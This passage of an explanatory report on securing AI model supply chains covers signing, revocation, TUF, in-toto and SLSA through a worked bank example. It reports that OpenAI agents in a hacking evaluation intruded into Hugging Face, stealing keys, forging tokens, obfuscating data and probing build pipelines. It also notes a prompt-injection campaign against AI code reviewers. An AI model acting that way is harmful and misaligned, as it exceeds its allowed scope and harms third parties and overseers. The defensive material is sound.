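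Outsiders find these checks much harder. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) explains that users who want to check how a container image was built must know who builds it, which identity signs its provenance, which builder the provenance should name and which repository the source comes from. They need to know this for every project they use, and few people check. The Kubernetes project's solution is a signed verification summary, which lets users check one statement instead. However, they must then trust that whoever made the summary checked properly.

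The operator looks for new signers and exemptions in the allowlist, new members and tokens in the hub account, and edits to the build workflows. The check requires the full history of changes, because an attacker may add a signer, deploy a model and then remove the signer. Comparing only the start and end of the period would miss this.

Workflow files deserve particular attention. Elastic Security Labs' *CI/CD pipeline abuse* describes a campaign in September 2025 in which attackers added workflow files to 817 repositories and stole 3,325 secrets. Elastic released a tool that searches each change for more than 50 warning signs, then passes the change to the language model Claude for review. The tool's bundled examples include 19 malicious changes but only four harmless ones, too few to estimate its false alarm rate. Elastic also reports that an automated campaign in February 2026 used prompt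 injection, text meant to mislead a language model, against AI code reviewers, so a person should still approve changes to a release workflow.

The search for altered records should begin at the earliest time the thief could have had the credential, which may be long before anyone noticed the theft. Elastic notes that the tokens used in the Trivy attack were still valid weeks after they were stolen.

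The use of a stolen key to sign identity tokens is especially difficult to trace. A service normally creates a record when it issues a token, but a thief with the key makes tokens elsewhere, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out. An auditor can compare the tokens that services accepted with the issuer's records. An accepted token that is missing from those records is probably forged. This comparison requires logs from both the services and the issuer, and trackr.live notes that Amazon's managed Kubernetes service leaves audit logging off by default. Turning it on after an attack does not recover the missing records.

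### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An intruder spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's models carried out the attack during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face released its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

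The intruder gained access that it could have used to alter trust records. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) recounts that the intruder read a stored object holding 136 keys. It also obtained a key that signs identity tokens, which let it create tokens that the company's services accepted as genuine. It gained write access to a small number of source repositories and opened a pull request to probe the build pipeline.

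noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and Delinea summarize what the company found when it looked for tampering:

| Check | What the review found | What the finding depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stored digests | Published container images and packages matched the expected digests | An intruder who could not change the expected digests |
| Source and workflows | No unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes | A complete and unaltered repository history |
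| Use of the signing key | The forged tokens appeared only in reads of the intruder's own datasets | Logs from every service that accepted the tokens |
| Database access | The intruder read one internal database, with no sign of writes or bulk extraction | Database and network logs for the whole period |

The digest comparison is the strongest of these findings because it doesn't depend on reconstructing what the intruder did. If a package still has the digest that the company recorded before the attack, nobody has changed the package, however much access the intruder had.

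The other findings depend on logs. In extracts published in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says its reconstruction covers the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover. Many came from the intruder's own logs on an outside machine. Some evidence was hard to read because the intruder had split, encoded and compressed its data. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company found after decoding the logs. An auditor who stopped there would have investigated too few credentials.

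Hugging Face used AI to process this volume of evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models' safeguards blocked analysis of the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. It advises other operators to choose and test such a model before they need one.

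During the attack, the company's security tools produced warnings and connected some of them, but did not raise the alert's priority or call the on-call team. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. A laboratory that monitors Rekor faces the same risk if its alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

### Is "no evidence of tampering" enough?

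Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering, but tampering was possible because the intruder had permission to write to some repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* therefore recommends distinguishing between access, modification and publication. The intruder accessed the source repositories and could modify them, but the company found no unauthorized change that reached its published software.

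Some controls limited what the intruder could do. The company's systems denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys. trackr.live reports that a rule on what the build pipeline may execute also stopped malicious edits to build scripts from taking effect. These controls blocked particular routes, but others may have been open.

How reassuring a clean search is depends on how likely the search was to find tampering. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a probability *p* that the intruder altered something, and the search would find an alteration with probability *d*. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

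*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If the initial probability of alteration is 10% and a search that finds half of all alterations turns up nothing, the probability falls only to about 5%. If the search finds 99% of alterations, it falls to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and in a real case *d*, the share of alterations a search finds, is hard to estimate, especially if the intruder deleted logs. Complete digests raise *d* for changed files to almost 100%, so they are worth storing before an attack.

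In its July 16 disclosure, the company said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean, but for public models, datasets and Spaces it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The weaker claim about models may reflect the difficulty of checking them, since most belong to other people, who can change them.

The bank only needs to answer this question for Heron. If it saved Heron's digests before July 9, when the campaign began, it can download the pinned revision again and compare the new digests with the saved ones. A match would show that this copy of Heron is unchanged, even if Hugging Face had missed something. If the bank first downloaded Heron after the attack, it would need digests from the laboratory or from another customer who had an earlier copy.

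Outside investigators have supported much of the company's account. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports retrieving 510 of the 544 objects found in two public repositories that the intruder used for storage. The uploads covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108, so they confirm only part of the timeline. By late August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, had published an independent investigation. According to breached.company, it agreed with the accounts of Hugging Face, OpenAI and JFrog on the forensic evidence. Agreement about what the intruder did makes an undiscovered change less likely, but investigations that rely on the same surviving logs can miss the same changes.

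### Testing a model's claimed origin from its weights

An audit may find a model that is described as a fine-tuned version of Heron but for which nobody saved a digest. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, can test that claim by comparing the two models.

The kit works in two stages, according to Help Net Security. It first compares the models' configurations without loading any weights, and classifies a pair as related if their architecture specifications are identical. If the result is unclear, it compares five features of the weights:

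- how the model's internal representations of words relate to one another
- how large those representations are, which reflects how often words appeared in training
- the values in small normalization layers, which fine-tuning barely changes
- how the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers

The kit combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. If it can't compute one of the features, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the rest. It leaves the tokenizer out of the score because unrelated models often share one.

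Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, with a score of 0.70 as the threshold. The kit made four errors, for an accuracy of 96.4%. The other reported rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognized every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy in the test. The errors involved drastic changes, such as training a four-layer model to imitate a twelve-layer one, and Cisco considers such cases a fundamental limit of comparing weights.

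The kit may be less reliable against deliberate deception. An unrelated model trained with Heron's exact architecture could presumably pass the first stage, since many model families use the same standard parts. An auditor who suspects fraud should insist on comparing the weights too.

False matches are also more likely in a search than in a single comparison, because the kit can compare an unknown model with about 150 base models in Cisco's database. If it wrongly matched one in 56 unrelated pairs, as in the test, a search of 150 unrelated models would produce two or three false matches on average. The true rate could be quite different, because the test produced only one error and Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs. A match is therefore a reason to investigate further. The search also cannot identify a base model that is missing from the database.

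A backdoored copy of Heron would probably still match the original, so the kit is most useful to the bank for finding a complete substitution, such as an unrelated model published under Heron's name. If the original files are available, comparing digests is faster and more sensitive.

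## How does a registry recover after a key or account is stolen?

To recover, a registry has to cut off the thief's access, decide which signatures to keep trusting, and get that decision to every machine that checks models. Cutting off access is the simplest part, but it is easy to leave unfinished. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy*, the attackers who repointed the Trivy add-on's version tags used credentials from a break-in weeks earlier because the project had not fully revoked them. Deciding which signatures to trust is harder because the same key produced both the owner's signatures and the thief's.

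### Which earlier signatures still count?

Suppose the laboratory signs Heron with a long-lived key and a certificate. A thief copies the key on March 10, and the laboratory finds out on March 24. By then the key has made three signatures:

| Signature | Signer | Date | Revocation dated March 24 | Revocation dated March 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1.0 | Laboratory | March 3 | Accept | Accept |
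| Heron 1.1 | Laboratory | March 14 | Accept | Reject |
| Altered Heron | Thief | March 18 | Accept | Reject |

The certificate authority can choose the earlier date even though it acts on March 24. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-12* (2021), a rule for code-signing certificates, defines the revocation date as the time the certificate first became invalid and lets the authority correct it later. Entrust's *Code Signing Revocation Requirements Updated* (2023) explains that backdating is meant to set a time before the theft, so that signatures made after that time are no longer trusted.

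This only works if the verifier knows when each signature was made. The date a signer writes can't be trusted, because the thief can set a computer's clock to March 2. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes a procedure in which the signer sends the service a hash of the signature and gets back a signed token containing that hash and the current time. The verifier checks that the token belongs to the signature and that its time falls within the certificate's validity period. If the authority has revoked the certificate, the token's time must also be before the revocation date.

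The token proves that the signature existed by a certain time. The thief cannot get a token for March 2 on March 18, so backdating fails. But the service receives only a hash and does not record who sent it, so the tokens cannot show that the laboratory signed Heron 1.1 and the thief signed the altered version. The laboratory has to work that out from its own release records and sign Heron 1.1 again with a new key. A verifier would also reject the signature on Heron 1.0 if nobody had timestamped it until March 20.

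The date of the theft is often uncertain as well. If the laboratory wrongly concluded that it happened on March 20, the altered Heron would remain valid. A safer cutoff is the last moment the laboratory knows the key was secure. This rejects more genuine releases, but the laboratory can quickly sign them again if it has reliable copies of their digests.

A user can also wait before relying on a new signature. Adams and colleagues note that a policy can give signers a fixed period to report a stolen key, and that a signature may not be guaranteed valid until that period ends. With a two-week wait, the bank would not have loaded the altered Heron before April 1, a week after the laboratory discovered the theft. The wait would also delay urgent fixes by two weeks.

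### Can the recorded time be wrong?

Someone who steals a timestamp service's key can issue tokens for any date, so nobody can trust a token from that key on its own. Adams and colleagues suggest that a record of all issued tokens may help to separate genuine ones from backdated ones. Getting tokens from two separate services also reduces the risk.

Sigstore's documents conflict on whether the times in its log, Rekor, can be altered. *Security Model* says they are impossible to tamper with later. The more specific *Timestamps* says that in the first version of Rekor, the time comes from the log's internal clock and is not part of the tree of hashes, so whoever controls the log could change it without detection. Version 2 no longer supplies signed times, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says signing programs will get them from a separate timestamp service. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* says that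 one NVIDIA project will not sign to the new log without such a service.

Verifiers can also rely on the wrong timestamp. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-48816* describes a flaw in Sigstore's JavaScript libraries, which could accept a log time that the accompanying proof did not protect. An attacker who supplied the signature bundle could influence whether the certificate was judged valid. A thief who had kept a throwaway key could presumably have used it long after its certificate expired. Version 3.1.1 fixes the flaw.

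### Why short-lived certificates are not enough

A keyless certificate lasts minutes, so a thief who signs through the laboratory's account loses the ability to sign soon after the laboratory regains the account. By contrast, ordinary code-signing certificates issued since March 2026 may last up to 460 days under the industry rules in *Certificate operational periods and key pair usage periods*.

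If the thief has already signed the altered Heron at 14:03 with a certificate valid from 14:00 to 14:10, that signature will still verify years later, just as the laboratory's own signatures do. Sigstore designed Fulcio to avoid revoking certificates. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that Sigstore does not handle the compromise of a user's account. The bank therefore needs its own rule to reject the thief's signatures.

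The log can help the bank write that rule. Sigstore's *Don't Panic*, a guide to recovering from a stolen account, recommends searching Rekor for everything the account signed and asking the real owner which signatures are genuine. The guide's example searches by email address. NVIDIA found that the first version of Rekor could not search by the identity in a keyless certificate, and version 2 has no search index. A laboratory that signs from an automated job should therefore keep its own list of its log entries. Its monitor can add each entry to the list as it appears in the log.

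### Rejecting a key, an identity, a digest or a period

The bank can reject the thief's work in several ways, with different side effects.

| What the bank rejects | What it stops | Which good models it also rejects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signing key | Signatures made with that key | Those signed after the revocation date, or all of them if there are no trusted times | Little use for keyless signing, where every signature has a new key |
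| The signer's identity | Everything signed by that account or job | All its releases, until another accepted identity signs them | Misses signatures under any other identity the thief holds |
| A digest | One exact set of files | None | The thief can change one byte and sign again |
| An identity during a set period | Everything it signed between two dates | Releases from that period | Depends on the right dates and trustworthy times |

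During the emergency, the bank can remove the laboratory's identity from its policy, which blocks further bad models even if nobody has found them yet. This may also prevent Heron from restarting, so the bank should first have its own reviewers sign a version it knows is good.

Once the laboratory regains control of its account, the bank can restore the identity. Sigstore presents this as an advantage of keyless signing, since a stolen long-lived key can never return to use. But restoring the identity also makes the thief's old signatures acceptable again, so the bank has to keep permanently blocking either the bad digests or everything signed while the thief controlled the account.

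Some signing services can also revoke a single signature. On Amazon's service, revoking a container image's signature makes later attempts to deploy that image fail, and the operator cannot undo the revocation, according to AWS's *Revoke signatures generated by Signer*.

### What reaches copies already downloaded?

A revocation affects a downloaded model only when a program checks the model again using up-to-date information. If the bank verifies Heron once and then loads it from its own disk for a year, neither the laboratory nor the hub can stop the altered version from running. A cluster without internet access also can't apply the revocation until someone copies the new rules onto it.

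OpenAI's replacement of its certificate for signing Mac applications is an example of a wider recall. In spring 2026, malware in a compromised version of the developer tool Axios ran in a job that held the certificate. OpenAI concluded that the certificate had probably not been stolen but treated it as if it had, as Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach* reports. It first stopped the old certificate from being used for new notarizations, the approvals that macOS looks for in an application. OpenAI's *Axios developer tool compromise* set full revocation for May 8, after which macOS would block new downloads and launches of applications signed with the old certificate.

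OpenAI replaced its certificates again after the TanStack attack, and *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* gave June 12 as the revocation date. OpenAI found no sign of misuse either time. AppleInsider's *Another OpenAI hack puts ChatGPT Mac users on an update deadline* warned that older installed versions might stop working after that date. Revocation can stop these copies from running because the operating system checks applications. Few model-serving systems do anything similar, so the bank has to search its own machines for copies with the bad digest and replace each one.

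The delay before full revocation gave users time to update, but it also left the old certificate partly usable. The rules for code signing allow such a delay. Entrust describes an exception that lets a software supplier such as Microsoft request one when immediate revocation would also invalidate legitimate signatures.

Replacing a key can also break allowlists. OpenAI told companies that they needed to update rules matching its certificate's fingerprint, but might not need to change rules matching its Apple team identifier. Similarly, an allowlist that lists the laboratory's old key will reject every new Heron release until somebody updates it.

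### How The Update Framework divides the work

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing files in a way that survives the theft of some keys. It grew out of work on software updates, but it doesn't depend on what the files contain, so they could be model weights. TUF splits the registry's authority among four main roles, each with its own keys and signed file. The expiry times below are invented for a registry that hosts Heron.

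| Role | What its file contains | How the registry keeps the keys | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for all four roles, and how many must sign | Offline, with several holders | 1 year |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file, and any delegations | Offline | 90 days |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline if possible, though some projects automate it | 7 days |
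| Timestamp | The version and digest of the current snapshot file | Online, in an automated job | 1 day |

The targets role can delegate part of its authority, so the registry could trust the laboratory's keys only for files under the laboratory's own name. Someone who stole another publisher's key then couldn't sign a version of Heron that the bank would accept. After a theft of the laboratory's key, the registry replaces it by signing a new targets file that lists a different key.

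The bank's program starts with a root file that it obtained through a separate, trusted channel. To fetch Heron, it does the following:

1. Download any newer root files, one version at a time. The required number of keys from the previous version and from the new one must have signed each file.
2. Download the timestamp file and check its signature, version number and expiry date.
3. Download the snapshot file, compare it with the timestamp file, and make the same checks.
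4. Download the targets file and the laboratory's delegated file, check both, and find the entry for Heron.
5. Download Heron and compare its size and digests with that entry.

The first step lets a program that has been offline for years follow the chain of key changes to the current keys. It also prevents a thief with too few root keys from replacing the others.

### Rollback and freeze attacks

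In a rollback attack, an attacker gives the bank an older, validly signed version of Heron, perhaps one with a known fault. Under TUF, the bank's program keeps a record that the laboratory's file was at version 8, so it rejects version 7. This works even for models the bank has never downloaded, because the snapshot file lists the version numbers for every publisher.

The protection depends on saved files, so a new Pod with an empty disk has no record of version 8 and relies on expiry dates alone. The bank should therefore store TUF's files where they survive a restart, or let one long-running service fetch models for the whole cluster.

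In a freeze attack, someone keeps sending the bank the same old files so it never learns about an update or a revoked key. No version number goes down, but the timestamp file expires after a day, and the attacker cannot sign a new one. The program then reports a possible attack. TUF cannot force the update through and leaves the response to the application.

How much a stolen key weakens these protections depends on which role it belongs to. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) lists what an attacker who also controls the user's downloads could do with the keys for each combination of roles. The paper calls the snapshot role the "release" role. The table applies the paper's results to the invented expiry times.

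| Roles whose keys the attacker controls | Can the attacker install a malicious model? | Longest possible freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | 7 days |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No, but can combine files from different moments | 90 days |
| Targets | No | No longer than normal |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | 1 year |
| Root | Yes | No limit |

The reassuring result for the targets role may not apply if the registry's automated jobs sign a new snapshot and timestamp whenever a publisher uploads something. A thief with the laboratory's signing keys and upload account then gets those signatures without stealing anything more, and Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to stealing the key. The laboratory should therefore require at least two of its own keys for each release.

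An attacker with the timestamp and snapshot keys can also raise the version numbers so high that every later genuine update looks like a rollback. To recover, the root role replaces those keys. Programs that see the change delete their saved timestamp and snapshot files, so they can accept lower version numbers again.

Recovery is much harder if the attacker has enough root keys to replace all the others. The registry then has to reach every user through another channel, and the specification describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible". Expiry dates also fail if an attacker can set back the clock on the user's machine.

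### How much does a threshold help?

Suppose the registry gives five people one root key each and requires three signatures. If a thief steals each key independently with probability 0.05 in a given year, the probability of getting at least three is:

- exactly three keys: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.00113
- exactly four keys: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.00003
- all five keys: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

The total is about 0.0012, or one chance in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single key. Requiring more signatures reduces the risk further, but makes it more likely that the owners cannot sign when they need to. The last column is based on an assumed probability of 0.05 that each holder is unavailable.

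| Signatures required out of five | Chance that a thief has enough keys | Chance that too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

These figures also assume that the registry replaces its keys every year. If it keeps the same five keys for two years, a thief has more time to collect them, and the chance of stealing three rises to about 0.8%, nearly seven times the one-year figure.

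The assumption of independence matters most. If all five people sign through accounts at one identity provider, an intruder there can sign as all of them. Let *q* be the probability of such an intrusion. The total risk is:

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.0012

If *q* is 0.01, the risk is about 1.1%, almost ten times the earlier figure. If *q* is 0.05, it is about 5.1%, and five keys protect the registry no better than one. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together have "the security properties of a single key". They advise keeping keys on separate systems and creating them with different software, since a single flaw could otherwise expose them all.

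### Does any model hub use TUF?

It is unclear whether any model hub uses The Update Framework (TUF) for models. Elsewhere, the Python Software Foundation held a public ceremony in October 2020 to create TUF keys for PyPI, according to TUF's own history. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its services' keys. Any three of five offline root keys are enough to approve a change, and people in different places and organizations hold those root keys. If someone steals Fulcio's key, Sigstore can mark it as compromised from a certain time, so that earlier signatures still verify.

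A bank that checks a keyless signature on Heron may therefore depend on TUF already. But in that case TUF protects the keys for checking Fulcio's certificates. The bank cannot learn from it which version of Heron is current or whether the laboratory has withdrawn one.

The size of the snapshot file would be a practical problem for a large hub. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI when it had just over 8,000 libraries, and gave each one its own delegated role. The snapshot file took up about 1.5 megabytes before compression. At the same size per entry, the file for two million models would be about 375 megabytes, and it would change whenever anyone published a new version. A hub could shrink it by delegating to accounts instead of individual models. The current specification also makes the digests in the snapshot file optional and lets a registry group many files under one role.

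## Which validation designs resist a compromised signer, pipeline or registry?

A validation design resists a compromise if the attacker still needs something that a separate person or system controls. TUF applies this principle with key thresholds, and other designs apply it to source code, builds, approvals and the hardware that runs the model. These designs can stop most attacks that begin with one stolen credential. They work less well against an attacker inside the pipeline, and least well at the training step, because outsiders can rarely repeat it.

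### Signing keys that build steps cannot reach

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, builds its Python packages in one step and signs them in another. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) explains that packaging a Python project can run any code in it, so if the same step also signed the package, an attacker who had changed the repository could reach the signing key. SLSA Build Level 3 requires the build platform to provide a similar separation.

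This design assumes that the signing step is secure and receives the right files. An attacker in the build can still give the signer a bad file, as they could if Heron's release job were split in two. To catch this, Datadog has the user's machine unpack the package and compare its files with the source code that a developer signed using a hardware key. A hijacked pipeline therefore cannot add code that no developer released.

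The comparison is possible because the package is an archive of source files. The bank could check Heron's configuration and chat template in the same way, but not the weights, because they come from training and have no source file to compare them with.

### Source attestations and approval by two people

The keyv attacker got malicious code into a genuine release with one maintainer's account. The Source Track, a newer part of the SLSA standard, addresses this kind of attack. The platform that hosts the source code signs an attestation for each revision, stating which rules it enforced when somebody made the change. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

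| Source level | What the project and platform must do | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use version control | Confusing one revision with another |
| 2 | Keep the full history and record who changed what | Erasing a malicious change or moving a tag |
| 3 | Enforce the project's own rules continuously | Skipping a required test or check |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches | Releasing malicious code from one stolen account |

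A source attestation describes only a source revision, so the verifier has to link that revision to the finished model. It does this by reading the source revision from the model's build provenance and requiring a source attestation for the same revision. Otherwise an attacker could build from an unreviewed branch and present the attestation for a reviewed one.

The rules must also remain in force continuously. If an administrator disables the review rule, adds a change and enables the rule again, the platform must restart its record of how long the rule has applied. This record exposes the gap only if it is accurate, and SLSA advises users to reject a platform's claims unless they trust the platform's controls on its own administrators.

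Exceptions can defeat the review requirement. In SLSA's example, a project lets people change documentation without review, so an attacker can submit a malicious program named "help.md". A laboratory that exempted configuration files could similarly let an attacker change Heron's chat template without review. SLSA itself lets a project exempt trusted robots, such as programs that update dependencies.

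SLSA does not currently address reviewers who collude with the attacker, miss a disguised flaw or approve changes without reading them. It does require that reviewers see a meaningful view of each change, and warns about image files that appear only as unreadable binary data. Review can protect Heron's training code, template and configuration, but not its weights, which no reviewer can read.

An operator who wants code review should explicitly require Level 4. At Level 3, review is only one of the rules a project may choose, although a guest post published by SLSA (2025) lists mandatory code review among its examples of Level 3 controls. The standard's list of values for reporting a source level also stops at Level 3, so the bank should confirm that the laboratory's platform can report Level 4.

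Two people can also approve each change to an allowlist and the digest of each finished release. This catches releases that nobody planned, but an approver who sees only a digest cannot tell whether someone altered a planned release. Both kinds of approval delay urgent fixes and are impossible for a project with a single maintainer.

### in-toto layouts

In-toto, the framework behind the statement format in OMS and SLSA, can also check a whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a layout, a file that lists the steps, who may perform each one and which files may pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the digests of the files that went in and came out. A simple layout for Heron could look like this:

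| Step | Who may sign the record | Files allowed in | Files allowed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | The training cluster | Reviewed code and listed datasets | Heron's three files |
| Test | Any two of three reviewers | Exactly the files from training | None |
| Package | The packaging job | Exactly the files from training | Heron's container image |

To verify Heron, the bank's program does the following:

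1. Check the owner's signature on the layout and the layout's expiry date.
2. For each step, count the records with valid signatures from the people or machines allowed to perform it.
3. Check that the digests going into each step match those that came out of the earlier step.
4. Run any extra checks in the layout, such as unpacking the image and comparing its contents with the tested files.

If someone edits the chat template after testing, verification fails because the training record contains the digest b7e5 but the packaging job's record shows that it received 2d08. Verification also fails if someone skips the test, because the reviewers' records are missing.

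The damage from a stolen key depends on the step. The table applies the analysis by Torres-Arias and colleagues to Heron's layout.

| Keys the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| One reviewer's | Nothing, because the test needs two |
| Two reviewers' | Fake a passed test, but not change the files |
| The training cluster's | Supply altered weights, which the reviewers might catch |
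| The packaging job's | Supply an altered image, unless an extra check unpacks it |
| The layout owner's | Replace the whole process |

The owner's key therefore needs the most protection. in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* recommends that several owners sign the layout, and sets its sample layout to expire after four months. If somebody steals a step's key, the owner can publish a new layout that omits that key, and records signed with it will no longer count.

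A layout sets stricter limits on the files that enter and leave a step than on what happens inside it. It can list the command a step should run, but if the record shows a different command, verification usually produces only a warning. An attacker who takes over the packaging job while it holds its key can do as much as someone who steals the key.

Torres-Arias and colleagues, who designed in-toto, compared three real deployments of it with 30 supply-chain attacks on ordinary software from 2010 to January 2019. They estimated that in-toto could have addressed 83% to 100% of the attacks.

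In-toto added modest overhead at Datadog. Its files took up about 19% of the package repository, and verification added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation. The size of the records depends on the number of files, not their size, so the records would be tiny for a model with three files. Hashing the weights at every step would add much more overhead.

### Chained signatures and the IETF draft

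A layout works best when one owner can define the whole process, but open models are often modified by several unrelated parties. For example, a volunteer might compress Heron and a bank might then adapt the result. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes chaining signatures across such changes, in a plan with three levels. The first is an ordinary signature on a model, the second links that signature to those on the models it was derived from, and the third adds detailed attestations that software can check automatically against policies.

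The proposal does not specify how chaining would work. It describes chaining mainly in a single table entry, in a paper the group approved in September 2025 outside its standards process. Presumably the volunteer's signature on the compressed model would include the digest of the original Heron, so the bank could find and check the laboratory's signature too.

Such a link would show which original the volunteer claims to have used, but not that the volunteer compressed it honestly. The Coalition also wants verification to continue in a reduced form when earlier links are missing. This helps with older models, but an attacker could then delete a link to keep it from being checked. The bank should decide in advance which links it requires.

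Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a longer chain with five records:

- the training data, as the root hash of a Merkle tree covering every document
- the finished weights
- any quantized version, with the rounding error in each layer
- the deployment, which ties a signing key to the digest of the weights on the server
- each answer the model gives

Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so an auditor could start from a single answer and work back to the training data. The document is an individual's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a standard, and this version was set to expire on October 2, 2026.

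The links make it hard to replace one record unnoticed, but they don't prove that the records are true. A laboratory could train on one dataset but put the hash of another dataset's record in the weights record, and every signature would still verify. Sharif also acknowledges that someone who steals the provider's root key can forge the entire chain.

Spoczynski and Melara warn that checking signatures from dozens of contributors could become a bottleneck. Judging by the Datadog figures, the signatures themselves would probably add little delay.

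### Separate control of the store, the signer and the list

The bank can divide control among its own teams without waiting for a new standard. Suppose one team runs the model registry, a second controls the signing identity for approved models, and a third maintains the allowlist of digests. The cluster loads a model only if it comes from the registry, has a valid signature and its digest is on the allowlist.

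| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What still blocks an altered Heron |
|---|---|---|
| The registry | Replace Heron's files | The signature and the listed digest |
| The signer | Sign an altered Heron | The listed digest |
| The allowlist | Add the altered digest | The missing signature |

This separation works only if the rule identifying the expected signer is stored outside the allowlist, where the third team cannot change it. It also fails if one administrator account or login service controls all three systems, or if a cluster administrator acting alone can turn off the check.

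This design makes Heron less available, because a mistake or outage in any of the three systems can keep it from starting. Each team therefore needs someone on call.

### Independent rebuilders

A rebuilder is an independent party that builds software again from the same source and publishes the result. If the build is reproducible, an honest rebuild produces the same bytes, so any difference is a warning. Torres-Arias and colleagues describe a deployment in which Debian users can require a set number of rebuilders to agree before a package is installed. An attacker would then have to compromise that many rebuilders as well as Debian's own build machines.

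SLSA points out that rebuilders would not have shared TanStack's poisoned cache, so users who got the packages from rebuilders would have avoided the attack. Rebuilding would not have caught the malicious code in keyv, because it was in the source.

Reproducible builds are now practical for much ordinary software. In May 2026, Debian began keeping new packages out of its testing version if it could not reproduce them, according to an announcement quoted in *bits from the release team (Debian)* (Levsen, 2026). It's FOSS reported that 98.29% of the packages that work on every type of processor reproduced correctly (23,731 did and 414 did not). Packages compiled for one type of processor may be harder to reproduce.

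For models, rebuilding suits the steps after training. Packaging Heron mostly means copying files into an image, and several parties could repeat that with little computation if they used the same tools and settings. They could also repeat a quantization, though publishers rarely disclose everything needed.

### Summary attestations from a trusted verifier

Users can leave these checks to a verifier that signs a summary of the result, as in the Kubernetes project's scheme. Google (2022) describes a minimal rule in which users accept an artifact if a trusted party has verified its exact digest under the expected name. A summary can also let a laboratory keep details of its pipeline private, according to SLSA.

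The 2025 guest post demonstrates the method on a software package, using artificial attestations. Its policy checks that the output of each step, from source to build to release, is the input of the next. The user's program then checks the summary's signature and the package's digest, and confirms that the result was a pass and that the summary is recent enough, for example less than 24 hours old.

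The user also has to check that the name in the summary matches the one they requested. Otherwise an attacker could upload a bad model under another name, get an accurate summary for it, and put both files in Heron's place. The user must also accept a verifier's summaries only from the signer assigned to that verifier.

A summary can hide the verifier's mistakes. In the demonstration, the summary reports Build Level 3 for a package that the project's own workflow built on GitHub's hosted machines. The provenance for TanStack's build named the same type of builder, but SLSA later rated that build Level 2. The policy's published rules check which program verified the source, but not whether the source passed.

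The verifier's software can also be a weak point. In another demonstration, SLSA (2025) describes a release job that checks the provenance of the image containing its compiler before using it. The check is useful, but the sample loads the checking tool from the latest revision of the tool's repository. Anyone who took over that repository could change the check, much as the Trivy attackers reached LiteLLM through an unpinned scanner.

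Whoever controls the verifier's key can approve any model for everyone who relies on that verifier. The bank can reduce this risk by requiring two verifiers to agree, or by repeating some of the checks itself. To repeat them, it needs a summary that lists the attestations the verifier used, but the format makes that list optional.

### Hardware that reports what it loaded

All the designs so far check files or records before the model runs. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory and sign a statement identifying it, using a key built into the hardware. The statement covers the model's weights only if the program hashes them as it loads them and includes the digest in what the hardware signs. The bank can then compare this digest with the approved one before it sends the server any customer requests.

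Having the hardware report a digest of the weights as they load could reveal a model that somebody swapped between the admission check and loading. Isolation can also make it harder for other components of the server to alter the weights afterwards. However, the bank has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program that does the hashing, and the hardware will report the digest of a backdoored model just as accurately as that of a good one.

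The proposals for models are incomplete. The hardware attestation in Spoczynski and Melara's design depends on Intel's TDX Connect, which was not yet available in October 2025. TDX Connect is meant to extend the protected area from the CPU to the GPU. Sharif's draft includes a hardware statement in the deployment record, such as one for an NVIDIA H100, but its steps for verifying the full chain don't include checking that statement.

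### What if nobody can repeat the training?

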